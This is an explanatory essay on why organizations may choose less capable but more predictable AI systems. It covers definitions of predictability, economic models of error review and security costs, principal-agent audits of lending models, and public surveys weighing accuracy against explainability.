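# When organizations pay for predictability by choosing less capable AI systems

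## What predictability means and the ways to buy it

Organizations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually compare them on capability, which is how well a system performs a task on average. Testers measure this as accuracy or success rate. Some buyers also want predictability, which is the ability to foresee what a system will do, including when it will fail. The most capable system may not be the most predictable, and the buyer then has to decide how much capability to trade for predictability, or the reverse.

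In a hypothetical example, a bank is choosing between two models that estimate how much each loan applicant can afford to borrow. Model A gets 9,400 of 10,000 applications right, and the bank can find no pattern in its 600 errors. Model B gets only 9,100 right, but all 900 of its errors are among the 1,000 self-employed applicants. If the bank chooses model B, it can send the self-employed applicants to a loan officer and use the model for the other 9,000. With model A, it would have to check all 10,000 estimates to catch the errors, which would remove most of the benefit of using a model.

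An accuracy figure doesn't show whether an AI system's failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. An agent that fails on certain known tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) measures how predictable a system is by having someone forecast its chance of success in each case, then scoring the forecasts against what happened. The system's unpredictability is the score of the best forecaster available, so lower is better. One common choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The bank's best forecast for model A is a 94% chance of success every time, which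 gives 0.94 × 0.06² + 0.06 × 0.94², or about 0.056. For model B, the bank can forecast certain success for 9,000 applicants and a 10% chance for the self-employed, which gives 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²), or 0.009.

The result depends on who is forecasting. A bank with better analysts might find a pattern in model A's errors, which would make model A more predictable without any change to the model. A model that always fails gets a perfect score of zero, so predictability is not desirable on its own. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats choosing a system as a balance between how well it works and how well someone can forecast where it works.

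### Properties that are easy to confuse

Predictability is an umbrella term. Buyers, vendors and regulators use it for several properties, and a system can have one without the next.

Determinism means that the same input always gives exactly the same output. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often lack it even when the operator has switched off random word choice. The company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times on that setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers varied because servers process different people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, which changes the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the number and version of the chips as causes,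 and finds the problem worst in models that reason at length, where a tiny early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code and got 1,000 identical answers from the same model. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26, but the buyer would have given up no capability.

A deterministic system can be consistently wrong. If model B runs deterministically, it gives the same self-employed applicant the same bad estimate every time. A deterministic system's outputs can also be hard to foresee, because the system could still double its estimate when an applicant's income rises by one dollar.

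Consistency is a looser property than determinism and means that repeated runs of the same task give the same or nearly the same result. A model that words a refusal letter differently on each run but always refuses the same applicant is consistent without being deterministic. An agent that fails a task every time is as consistent as one that always completes it, and both get the highest score on the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

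Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct and check how a system reached a decision. It depends heavily on records. If the bank stores each application, the version of the model and every step of the process, an auditor can retrace an estimate even if a second run would have given a different one. Guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project, recommend documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions because this helps with both auditing and explanation. But an auditor could confirm every multiplication inside a neural network and still be unable to explain the decision to the applicant.

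The applicant wants explainability, which means that someone can state the reasons for a particular output in terms a person understands. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the standards committee, quotes the international standard on AI terminology. Under that standard, an explanation should answer "Why?" without trying to show that the decision was the best one. The standard defines predictability separately, as the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output".

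An explainable system can be inaccurate, and its errors can be hard to foresee. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the extreme example of a classifier that puts the same label on everything. If a bank used such a classifier to approve every loan, anyone could explain its decisions. But to know which approvals were mistakes, the bank would have to predict who would default, which is the problem it wanted the model to solve.

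That leaves foreseeable failure, which makes model B attractive because the buyer can tell in advance which cases the system will get wrong. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.) Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, hold that a less capable system is "substantially more deployable" than a more accurate one if its failures follow from identifiable features of the task and the other system's do not. In their high jump analogy, someone who knows that an athlete clears any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above that can predict the result at three metres, but someone who knows only that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts cannot, because that figure leaves out how high the bars were.

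Prunty and colleagues reason about organizations the same way the bank does. When a company knows where a system fails, it can put human checks and handovers at those points. Otherwise, it must either review everything, which uses up most of the savings, or accept a risk it cannot describe. This argument is sensible, but they did not test it. They make it in their introduction, based on earlier work. Their own data are capability profiles of six AI systems and the task requirements of 410 employees, and they did not compare two deployments.

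Some older work comes closer to a test. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions two entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest of navigation tasks for software agents. The more accurate entrant was also much harder to predict. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) goes further and shows how a model can match or beat another on every question and still do worse in use. Suppose one model correctly answers all arithmetic questions and nothing else. A second correctly answers all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions but fails at easier, single-variable calculus. People who try the first model use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. People who see the second solve hard calculus problems will also trust it with easier ones, which it gets wrong.

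To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements from people who saw a model's answer to one question and guessed how it would do on another. They used a statistical model of those guesses to estimate how well eight language models would match people's expectations. GPT-4 ranked first for a user content with better than even odds of a right answer, but last for a user who insists on 99% confidence. However, the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now long out of date, so the result is much better evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about current products.

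### Three ways to accept less capability

An organization can give up some capability for predictability by choosing a weaker model, keeping an older one, or restricting what a strong one may do.

The bank that takes model B accepts lower average accuracy from the first day, even though the better model is available.

Keeping an older model is a different decision, because part of its value lies in what its users have learned about it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who, after a year with a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy, has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor, unaware of this, goes on trusting it.

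Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game where online workers sorted objects with the help of an AI. Workers earned four cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one, or they could work out the answer themselves for no gain. To earn anything, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers did better than those who kept the old AI if the update only removed errors, but worse if it introduced new kinds of errors, because they had to learn again where the AI failed. So a case for keeping the older model can disappear if the developer avoids introducing new kinds of errors. Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure this. When they retrained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved, but it got wrong about 60% of the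 cases that the earlier version had got right.

A frozen model is a special case of keeping the old one. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, do not change after approval or release. Medical regulators call such a model "locked". The opposite is continuous learning, the term ISO/IEC (2022), the terminology standard, uses for training that goes on while the system is in use. The buyer may give up no capability at first, since the frozen model may be the best available, but the loss grows as better models come out. Freezing also does not make a model deterministic, since the model that produced 80 different answers for Thinking Machines had fixed parameters throughout.

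In a restricted deployment, the buyer gives up scope of use by confining a capable model to fixed steps, narrow permissions or human review. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an early example by Zhou and colleagues, who built a small filter to predict when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fail at reformatting data. Rejecting every request that the filter gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the right answers. That is a very good trade-off, though few filters for harder tasks are likely to match it.

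Evidence that buyers do one of these things is weak evidence that they do the others. A bank that has a loan officer check the output of the strongest available model is still paying for that model, and may want a stronger one next year so that the officer has less to correct. It would be wrong to count that bank as preferring weaker models. A hospital that keeps a frozen model may be avoiding a new approval or staff retraining, and may have bought the best model on the market when it last chose. A developer deciding what to build would draw different conclusions from these two cases.

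### Who demands it, and what it costs

Some demand for predictability is required, meaning that a law or regulator imposes it. If a law obliges the bank to tell refused applicants why, the bank needs an explainable model whatever its managers think of the trade-off. Voluntary demand is what would remain if the rule disappeared. The bank would often still buy some explainability, so one purchase can contain both kinds. The distinction matters for forecasting the market because required demand lasts only as long as the rule and covers only the property the rule names. For example, a duty to give reasons does not oblige anyone to buy a consistent model.

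Both kinds are easy to confuse with choices made for other reasons. Companies also choose small models because they are cheap, respond quickly, or can run on the company's own machines and keep its data private. These models may happen to be more predictable as well. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) compares two ways of running the same model on 2,414 test items about company policies. In one, the model reasons before deciding; in the other, which is cheaper, it decides at once. When the operators restarted the system, the method with reasoning changed its decision on 3.00% of items on average, compared with 0.29% for the direct method. Reasoning produced no detectable gain in accuracy, but the comparison did not establish that the two methods were equally accurate, and it covered only policies on which the model had been trained. A company that picks the direct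 method gets both a lower bill and steadier decisions, so its choice alone doesn't show which it wanted.

The price of predictability is the accuracy, profit or scope of use that a buyer gives up to get a more predictable system. Whether the buyer loses anything can depend on which of these is measured. The bank that chooses model B gives up three percentage points of accuracy, but it may lose no profit, or even gain some, if the errors it avoids and the checks it saves are worth more than the lost accuracy.

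A purchase trades capability for predictability only if a more capable option was available, the buyer knew about it, and predictability was the reason for rejecting it. The first condition fails for a bank that is not allowed to send customer records to an outside provider, because it never had the option of a model that runs only on that provider's servers. The second fails for a company that signed a contract two years ago and has not looked at the market since. The third is the hardest to establish from outside, because price, speed and privacy are often reasons to choose the same product. Establishing it usually takes the buyer's own records or an experiment that varies one feature at a time. Surveys rarely provide such evidence. Prunty and colleagues cite several in which business leaders name reliability as a major barrier to adopting AI, often ahead of cost or limited capability,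 but such an answer does not show that the respondent turned down a more capable model.

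## Economic models in which the weaker system is the better purchase

Even an organization that doesn't mind uncertainty can prefer the less capable of two systems. If mistakes are expensive and checking for them takes paid time, the organization can earn more with the less accurate system.

Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to process 1,000 claims. Each correctly processed claim is worth $10. An unnoticed error earns nothing and costs another L dollars in refunds and complaints. The insurer can pay someone $8 to review a claim and fix any error. System A gets 950 claims right, with no indication of which 50 are wrong. System B gets 880 right, but it flags 200 claims for review, including 110 of its 120 errors.

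If the insurer uses A without review, it earns 9,500 − 50L. With B, it spends $1,600 reviewing the flagged claims and ends up with 990 correct claims and 10 unnoticed errors, so it earns 9,900 − 1,600 − 10L, or 8,300 − 10L. The two systems earn the same when L is $30, and B earns more when L is higher.

The insurer could also have someone review everything A produces. This removes all the errors but costs $8,000, which leaves $2,000 whatever L is. It becomes the best way to use A once L passes $150. At L = $200, the insurer earns $2,000 with A and $6,300 with B, even though B makes more than twice as many errors.

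B's lead peaks at $4,800 when L = $150, then shrinks. Once L reaches $630, the insurer does best to review every claim with either system, so the choice between them no longer matters. In this example, then, the insurer would pay for foreseeable errors in the middle of the range, where errors cost enough to be worth finding but not enough to justify having a person review every claim.

The insurer prefers B for its flags, not its lower accuracy. If A also flagged 200 claims, and 45 of its 50 errors were among them, A would earn 8,350 − 5L, which is more than B earns at any value of L.

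Real systems may not offer flags this good. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that generative AI's errors look like correct answers to anyone without expertise in the subject, so the people who check them have to be experts. Their model sets the error rate separately from capability, because more advanced systems do not always make fewer errors of this kind. But some flagging is possible. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, cut the share of output needing review from 100% to 49% by making document tools cite sources and state their confidence.

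### What happens when reviewers are fallible

The example favors B by assuming that reviewers fix every error they are shown. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a 2026 simulation of payment checks in the main US food assistance program, assumes in its standard version that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and that failed corrections still take up their time. At that success rate, the insurer's return on B falls to 8,080 − 32L, and L has to exceed about $79, instead of $30, for B to beat A without review.

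However, reviewers are unlikely to do equally well with both systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, and infers that checking can become more expensive as a system becomes more accurate. Errors occur in one in 20 claims across all of A's output, compared with 11 in 20 of the claims B flags for review.

The reviewer's pay makes this worse. Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer effort worth $1 a claim, and the insurer pays a bonus for each claim that turns out right. A reviewer who approves all of A's output without checking still collects the bonus 95% of the time. Careful checking adds only five percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $20, twice what a correct claim is worth to the insurer. If A were 99% accurate, the bonus would have to be $100. On B's flagged claims, fewer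 than half of which are right before review, less than $2 is enough. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), building on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. Better payment schemes, which the paper also explores, can reduce the problem. But an insurer that simply pays a bonus for each correct claim would probably get less than $2,000 from reviewing everything A does.

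The insurer also needs to know how accurate the two systems are, and it may not find out by using them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because of the cases they choose to verify. Using a single value of L is also a simplification. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which considers AI systems that shop on a buyer's behalf, notes that a system can be more accurate on average and still make its few errors at the prices where sellers profit most. If B's ten unnoticed errors were all on large claims and A's 50 were all on small ones, the insurer could be better off with A.

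### When stronger systems get wider access

System A is the worse purchase because its errors are hard to find. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives a different reason for refusing a stronger system, which is that an attacker who takes it over may be able to do more damage.

In Choi's model, a firm decides how widely to deploy an AI system (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d). It takes three other things as given. One is the system's capability (θ). Another is the firm's readiness to use AI (μ), such as having well-organized workflows. The last is how severe a successful attack would be (λ), which depends on how well the firm has separated its data and limited permissions. The firm's profit is

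π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is what the firm gains from using the system. The second is the cost of reorganizing work around it, which rises faster as deployment expands. The third is the expected loss from attacks, which is the chance that one succeeds, α/(α + d), times the damage it does, λαθ. The last is spending on defence. Without attackers, the firm would pick α = θ + μ, so it would always use a more capable system more widely.

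To find the best level of defence, hold deployment fixed. One more dollar of defence reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm keeps spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). The best level of defence is therefore

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

provided that λθ is above 1. If it is lower, even the first dollar of defence saves less than a dollar, and the firm spends nothing.

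With this much defence, the chance of a successful attack is 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the defence spending gives a total security bill of α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting it from the gains leaves a profit of (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2, which is highest at

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The profit at that point is α*²/2, so whatever reduces the firm's best level of deployment also reduces its profit.

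A small increase in capability raises deployment, α*, by one unit per unit of capability because the system is more productive, and lowers it by √(λ/θ) units because attacks become more damaging. If θ is below λ, the reduction is larger, and a better system makes the firm use AI less and earn less. Above λ, improvements pay off again. If λ is 1 or less, they always pay off. When λθ is below 1, a simpler formula applies, α* = μ + θ(1 − λ), but the pattern is the same.

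The table shows a firm with λ = 2 and μ = 2.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment without attackers | Best deployment (α*) | Defence spending (d*) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.125 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

If the firm already has a system with capability 0.5, it should refuse every upgrade below 4.5. Choi's general rule, for systems worth defending, is that the firm should upgrade only if √θ(new) + √θ(old) is more than 2√λ. The decision therefore depends heavily on the firm's current system. A firm with the same λ whose current system is at 2 should accept any upgrade, because it is at the bottom of the dip. It would also gain from going back to 0.5.

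The model gives odd results when capability is very low. This firm's profit keeps rising as capability falls toward zero, and reaches 2 at zero, because the μ term adds to profit whenever the firm deploys a system, even a useless one. The model is therefore more useful for comparing two systems that both do real work than for determining how weak a system a firm should want.

Choi illustrates the rule with IBM's figures for the cost of data breaches in 2024, setting the global average of $4.88 million at λ = 1. This puts retail at 0.71, industrial companies at 1.14, financial services at 1.25 and healthcare at 2. In the model, with μ = 2, retailers and industrial companies accept an upgrade from 0.5 to 2, while financial and healthcare companies refuse it. The data determine the order of the industries, but which of them upgrade depends on the choice of scale. If Choi had set the average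 at 0.5, healthcare would be at 1 and every industry would upgrade. Choi says clearly that these numbers illustrate the model and do not estimate what companies do.

### What Choi's result depends on

The result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems broader access to their data and more authority to act, which is why θ appears in the damage term. Choi also lets access grow faster or slower than capability by replacing θ in that term with θ raised to a power γ. If γ is 0, a better system gets no more access than a worse one, and the firm always gains from upgrading. If γ is 2, access grows with the square of capability. In that case, as long as λ is above 1/4, every improvement reduces deployment once defence is worthwhile, and deployment never recovers. The firm in the table would stop using AI at a capability of about 1.64.

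The value of γ matters more than anything else in the model, but nobody has measured it. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The survey makes the assumption plausible, but as Choi acknowledges, it does not show that stronger systems get more access than weaker ones. No existing dataset records whether they do.

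A firm can also choose to make the assumption false. It can buy the stronger system and give it only the permissions each task needs (a restricted deployment). It can also separate its data so that a break-in spreads less far, which lowers λ. Refusing the upgrade makes sense only if these changes are too slow or too expensive. Choi argues that they often are, because firms build up their access controls over many years and cannot rebuild them quickly. But a firm that refuses for this reason is likely to change its mind once the changes are made, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it will want in the long run.

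The model leaves out some forces that would weaken the result. More capable AI might help with defence by detecting intruders or managing permissions. And if rivals learn to contain the stronger system and start using it, a firm may have to follow, even though the upgrade would otherwise have lowered its profit. In the other direction, firms are too willing to upgrade because some of the damage from a break-in falls on customers and business partners. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, counting both losses means the firm in the table should refuse everything below about 10.8, rather than 4.5.

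In Choi's model, the firm knows the odds of a successful attack and the average damage to expect. It refuses the upgrade to limit that damage, not because the new system is unpredictable. The model explains well why a firm might keep an older or weaker system, but that choice would count as paying for predictability only if the narrower access also made it easier to foresee what the system would do.

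### When the buyer and the builder want different things

An organization may also prefer a simple system because it does not trust the people who built the complex one. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this as a problem between a principal, who oversees the use of a model, and an agent, who builds it. Their examples include a financial regulator overseeing a lender, a hospital buying software from a vendor, and a company whose hiring manager uses a model to screen applicants.

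The agent can build a model with hundreds of variables, but the principal can understand only a short description of how its predictions relate to a few variables. She can insist on a simple model that uses only a few variables, so that she understands all of it and can set every weight herself. Or she can allow a complex model on condition that its short description matches what she wants. The agent will then comply on the variables in the description and do as he likes with the rest.

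Both options have a cost for the principal. A simple model misses whatever her own ideal model would have picked up from the other variables. A complex model picks it up, but may hide a disagreement that the short description does not reveal. Blattner and colleagues show when the complex model is better for her. Write f(A) for the predictions that the agent would like to make, f(P) for those that the principal would like, and xβ for the closest match that a few variables can give. She should allow the complex model if

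min E[(f(A) − f(P) − xβ)²] < min E[(f(P) − xβ)²]

where E is the average over all cases and "min" means that β takes its best value. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the description has done its work. The right side is the part of her own ideal model that a simple model cannot reproduce.

One of their examples concerns home-equity credit, which lets people borrow against their house. In good times, having it is a sign that someone will repay. In a recession it is a bad sign. The lender cares about the average, while the regulator cares about the recession. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the regulator's ideal model lowers the estimated chance of repayment by 10 percentage points for people with home-equity credit, and the lender's raises it by 5. A simple model that ignores the variable is off by 10 points from the regulator's point of view. A complex model that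 leaves the variable to the lender is off by 15, so the regulator should insist on the simple one. But if the lender's model lowered the estimate by 4 points, the complex model would be off by only 6, and banning it would make the regulator worse off. (This ignores how home-equity credit interacts with other variables, which is a further reason to allow the complex model.)

Requiring a simple model is a good policy only if the two sides disagree by more than the simple model leaves out. Blattner and colleagues write in the 2024 revision that the requirement is inefficient if the misalignment is limited and complex models are sufficiently better.

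A simple model can even create a conflict between buyer and vendor. Suppose a hospital and its vendor agree on how likely each kind of patient is to have a disease, but the vendor developed its software for a different mix of patients. A sufficiently flexible model can be right for every kind of patient, so the difference in mix doesn't matter. With a simple model, greater accuracy for some kinds of patients means less for others, and the best balance for the vendor's mix is not the best one for the hospital's.

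### How targeted audits change the answer

The comparison depends on which variables go into the short description. Many tools for explaining AI models identify the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that an overseer should generally look instead at the variables that best reveal the disagreement. In the home-equity example, past defaults might explain most of the lender's predictions, but the two sides already agree about past defaults. An audit that checks the weight on home-equity credit removes the conflict and leaves the lender free to use all other variables.

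The researchers tested this on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay, and the simple model used five. In the first test, the lender cared only about accurate predictions, while the regulator also wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. The researchers assumed the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The table shows how much more likely non-minority applicants were to be approved, and the average squared error of the predictions (lower is better).

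| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap and raised the prediction error by about 10%, while the regulator's simple model raised the error by about 22% and left a gap of one point. On these data, both sides were better off with a complex model and a targeted audit than with any of the simple models.

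However, the simple model does worse mostly because it has only five variables. Blattner and colleagues also report an ordinary linear model that used all 518 variables, with an error of 0.0959, less than 3% above the complex model's. This model is not transparent in their sense, because nobody could take in all the weights at once. But a bank that only needs to state how much each variable contributed to a score might accept it, and would then give up far less accuracy for explainability than the table suggests.

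In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict repayment in a recession. The researchers simulated one by assuming that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The complex model with a targeted audit again had a lower error in the recession than the regulator's simple model (0.1555 against 0.1752).

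The lender's view of the audit depends on the alternative. If the lender gives the recession a weight of 20%, as the researchers assumed, their figures imply an average error of about 0.131 for the complex model with a targeted audit, 0.142 for the regulator's simple model and 0.123 for a simple model that the lender designs itself. A lender that could avoid the audit by adopting its own simple model would therefore do so. Some organizations may likewise buy simple models to reduce scrutiny, without any particular need to understand them.

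*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) groups rules and checks by whether they apply before training, after training but before use, or once a model is in use. Blattner and colleagues concentrate on the middle stage. They note that penalties for bad outcomes could supplement the audit and make limits on complexity less necessary, but that such penalties come late and it is hard to tell whether a bad outcome came from a bad model or bad luck.

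A buyer such as a hospital has little reason to give up accuracy for transparency if it can test a vendor's model on the points where their interests differ. It has a better reason to buy the simple model when it cannot run that test or does not know what those points are.

### Paying to avoid variance and unknown odds

So far the insurer and Choi's firm have cared only about average results. Many organizations are also risk-averse: they would accept a lower average in return for less variation. Choi notes that a risk-averse firm would refuse upgrades in a wider range of circumstances. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes this preference in a model of whether to give a task to an employee or an AI system. The model adds a charge for risk, multiplied by the organization's sensitivity to risk, to the cost of each option, so an AI system with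 a lower direct cost can end up more expensive. A firm could use the same calculation to choose between a weaker and a stronger AI system, although the paper does not make that comparison.

Risk aversion is a fairly weak reason to choose the less capable system when it will handle many separate cases. If System A's errors are independent, the number of errors in 1,000 claims will usually be within about seven of the average, 50. At L = $20, a difference of seven errors changes the insurer's earnings by about $200, on an average of $8,500. Few insurers would give up much accuracy to avoid that variation. Risk aversion matters much more if errors occur together, for example because an update makes the system misread the same clause in every policy, or if one error could ruin the company.

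Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to rely on unknown odds. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on, although they have no reason to think their colour is rarer in the second.

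An insurer may be in the same position with a new AI system. At L = $20, System A earns $8,500 on average and System B earns $8,100, so an insurer that trusts the figures buys A. Now suppose the insurer has used B for years and knows its record, but thinks A could make from 30 to 70 errors. With 70 errors, A would earn $7,900. An insurer that judges each system by its worst plausible result would choose B, even if its best guess for A is 50 errors. Testing A on more claims could narrow the range and reverse the decision, but it would not change the choice of an insurer that objects to the variation that remains when it knows the odds.

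## Experiments on whether people trade accuracy for explanation

The economic models describe when an organization would gain by choosing a weaker system. To study whether people would make that choice, researchers have mainly asked members of the public to weigh accuracy against explainability, and the answer depends heavily on how they ask.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. They first asked how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained, even if it performed accurately. In two nationally representative samples, answers averaged 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. People cared more about explanation when more was at stake, or when the AI was allocating scarce resources, such as vaccines. Another 261 people rated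 systems that were between 60% and 90% accurate, and they wanted explanations almost as much from the most accurate systems as from the least accurate.

None of these answers required participants to give up any accuracy. In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants placed a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, both groups favored accuracy, and they favored it more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people want explanations more. In the larger study, though, the effect of stakes was extremely small.

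The slider is a poor guide to how much accuracy people would give up. One end represents a useless system, while a real buyer is more likely to face a small gap, like the bank's choice between 94% and 91% accuracy. Judging from the published figures, the average answer was also only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions varied widely. Participants had also read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues think this wording may have inflated the preference for accuracy.

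### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear experts and deliberate for several days before they vote. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two five-day juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, each with 18 jurors. The jurors considered three systems in four cases. The table shows how all 36 voted.

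| Case | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health cases, jurors thought a right answer mattered far more than the reasons for it. One group said of a kidney match that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the hiring and criminal justice cases, they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time and show an offender what to work on. They also worried more about biased data in these cases, and they doubted that there was always one best person for a job, which made accuracy less meaningful in hiring.

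These reasons suggest that jurors would treat lending more like recruitment than like stroke, since a refused borrower can also act on an explanation. But the choice of witnesses may explain part of the difference between the health cases and the others. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from anyone the system would assess. The recruitment result also comes mostly from one jury. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle system, while Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three.

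### Surveys that vary several features at once

In a conjoint survey, respondents choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the choices. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 1,027 Danish adults each made 12 such choices between AI systems for hospitals. Whether a physician remained responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total influence on their choices, explainability for 27.3%, and performance for only 6.6%.

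These weights depend on the options the survey offered. The worst system performed as well as a physician, so respondents never had to risk worse care to get an explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including weaker systems would probably have changed the weight given to performance. They left them out because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce them.

In the scores behind the weights, a system gains 0.267 points if it is significantly better than a physician and loses 0.319 if it is only as good. It gains 1.106 if its decisions are as explainable as a physician's, loses 0.270 if they are less explainable, and loses 0.836 if no explanation is available. The average respondent would therefore prefer a fully explainable system that only matches a physician (0.787) to a significantly better one with no explanation (−0.569).

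On the same scores, a system with physician-level performance and a limited explanation gets −0.589, almost the same as the better-performing, unexplained one. The British jurors faced roughly that choice in the two health cases, and they cast 64 votes for the more accurate system and seven for the partly explained one. So the absence of weak systems can't explain all of the difference between the two studies. The jurors also had five days to think, heard from people whose health depended on the decision, and were asked explicitly about accuracy and explanation, while the Danish respondents compared six features on a screen.

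Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the Danish survey with 596 people in Singapore in 2023. Responsibility again came first, at 31.5%, followed by explainability at 27.7%, while performance got about 9%. This supports the Danish ranking but doesn't address that survey's main weakness, because respondents were again offered no AI that performed worse than a doctor. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* summarizes a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which the gap between explainability (26.6%) and accuracy (20.6%) was much smaller. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% to 16.0%.

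Respondents in both the Danish and the Singaporean survey gave the most weight to human involvement in decisions, which need not reduce accuracy. A hospital can keep a doctor responsible for decisions while using the most capable system available, and the bank can have a loan officer check the output of the strongest model.

### From a patient's answer to a hospital's purchase

Conjoint surveys vary explainability separately from other features, so a hospital could use the results to judge which systems its patients would object to. Neither the Danish nor the Singaporean survey included a price, so the hospital could not estimate the monetary value of explainability from these results.

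The respondents were also imagining themselves as patients who, unlike a buyer, had no budget to keep to and nobody to answer to for a wrong decision. Clinicians may see this differently. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI, although they were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that physicians may want explanations because they have to account for their decisions to patients.

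A purchase usually needs the agreement of several people, so their average preference may not predict what the organization buys. If a hospital's doctors want the most accurate system but its lawyer refuses to approve any system that doesn't come with explanations, the hospital may buy a less accurate one, even though most of the people involved would have chosen the most accurate.

None of the experiments above asked managers, clinicians or procurement staff to choose between accuracy and explanation, and few studies have. Newer work still tends to recruit the public. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, for example, reports a conjoint survey of 3,000 Americans from December 2024 to January 2025. Surveys of companies reach buyers but rarely ask them to make this choice. For now, the experiments are better evidence of what an organization's customers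 prefer than of what the organization itself prefers.

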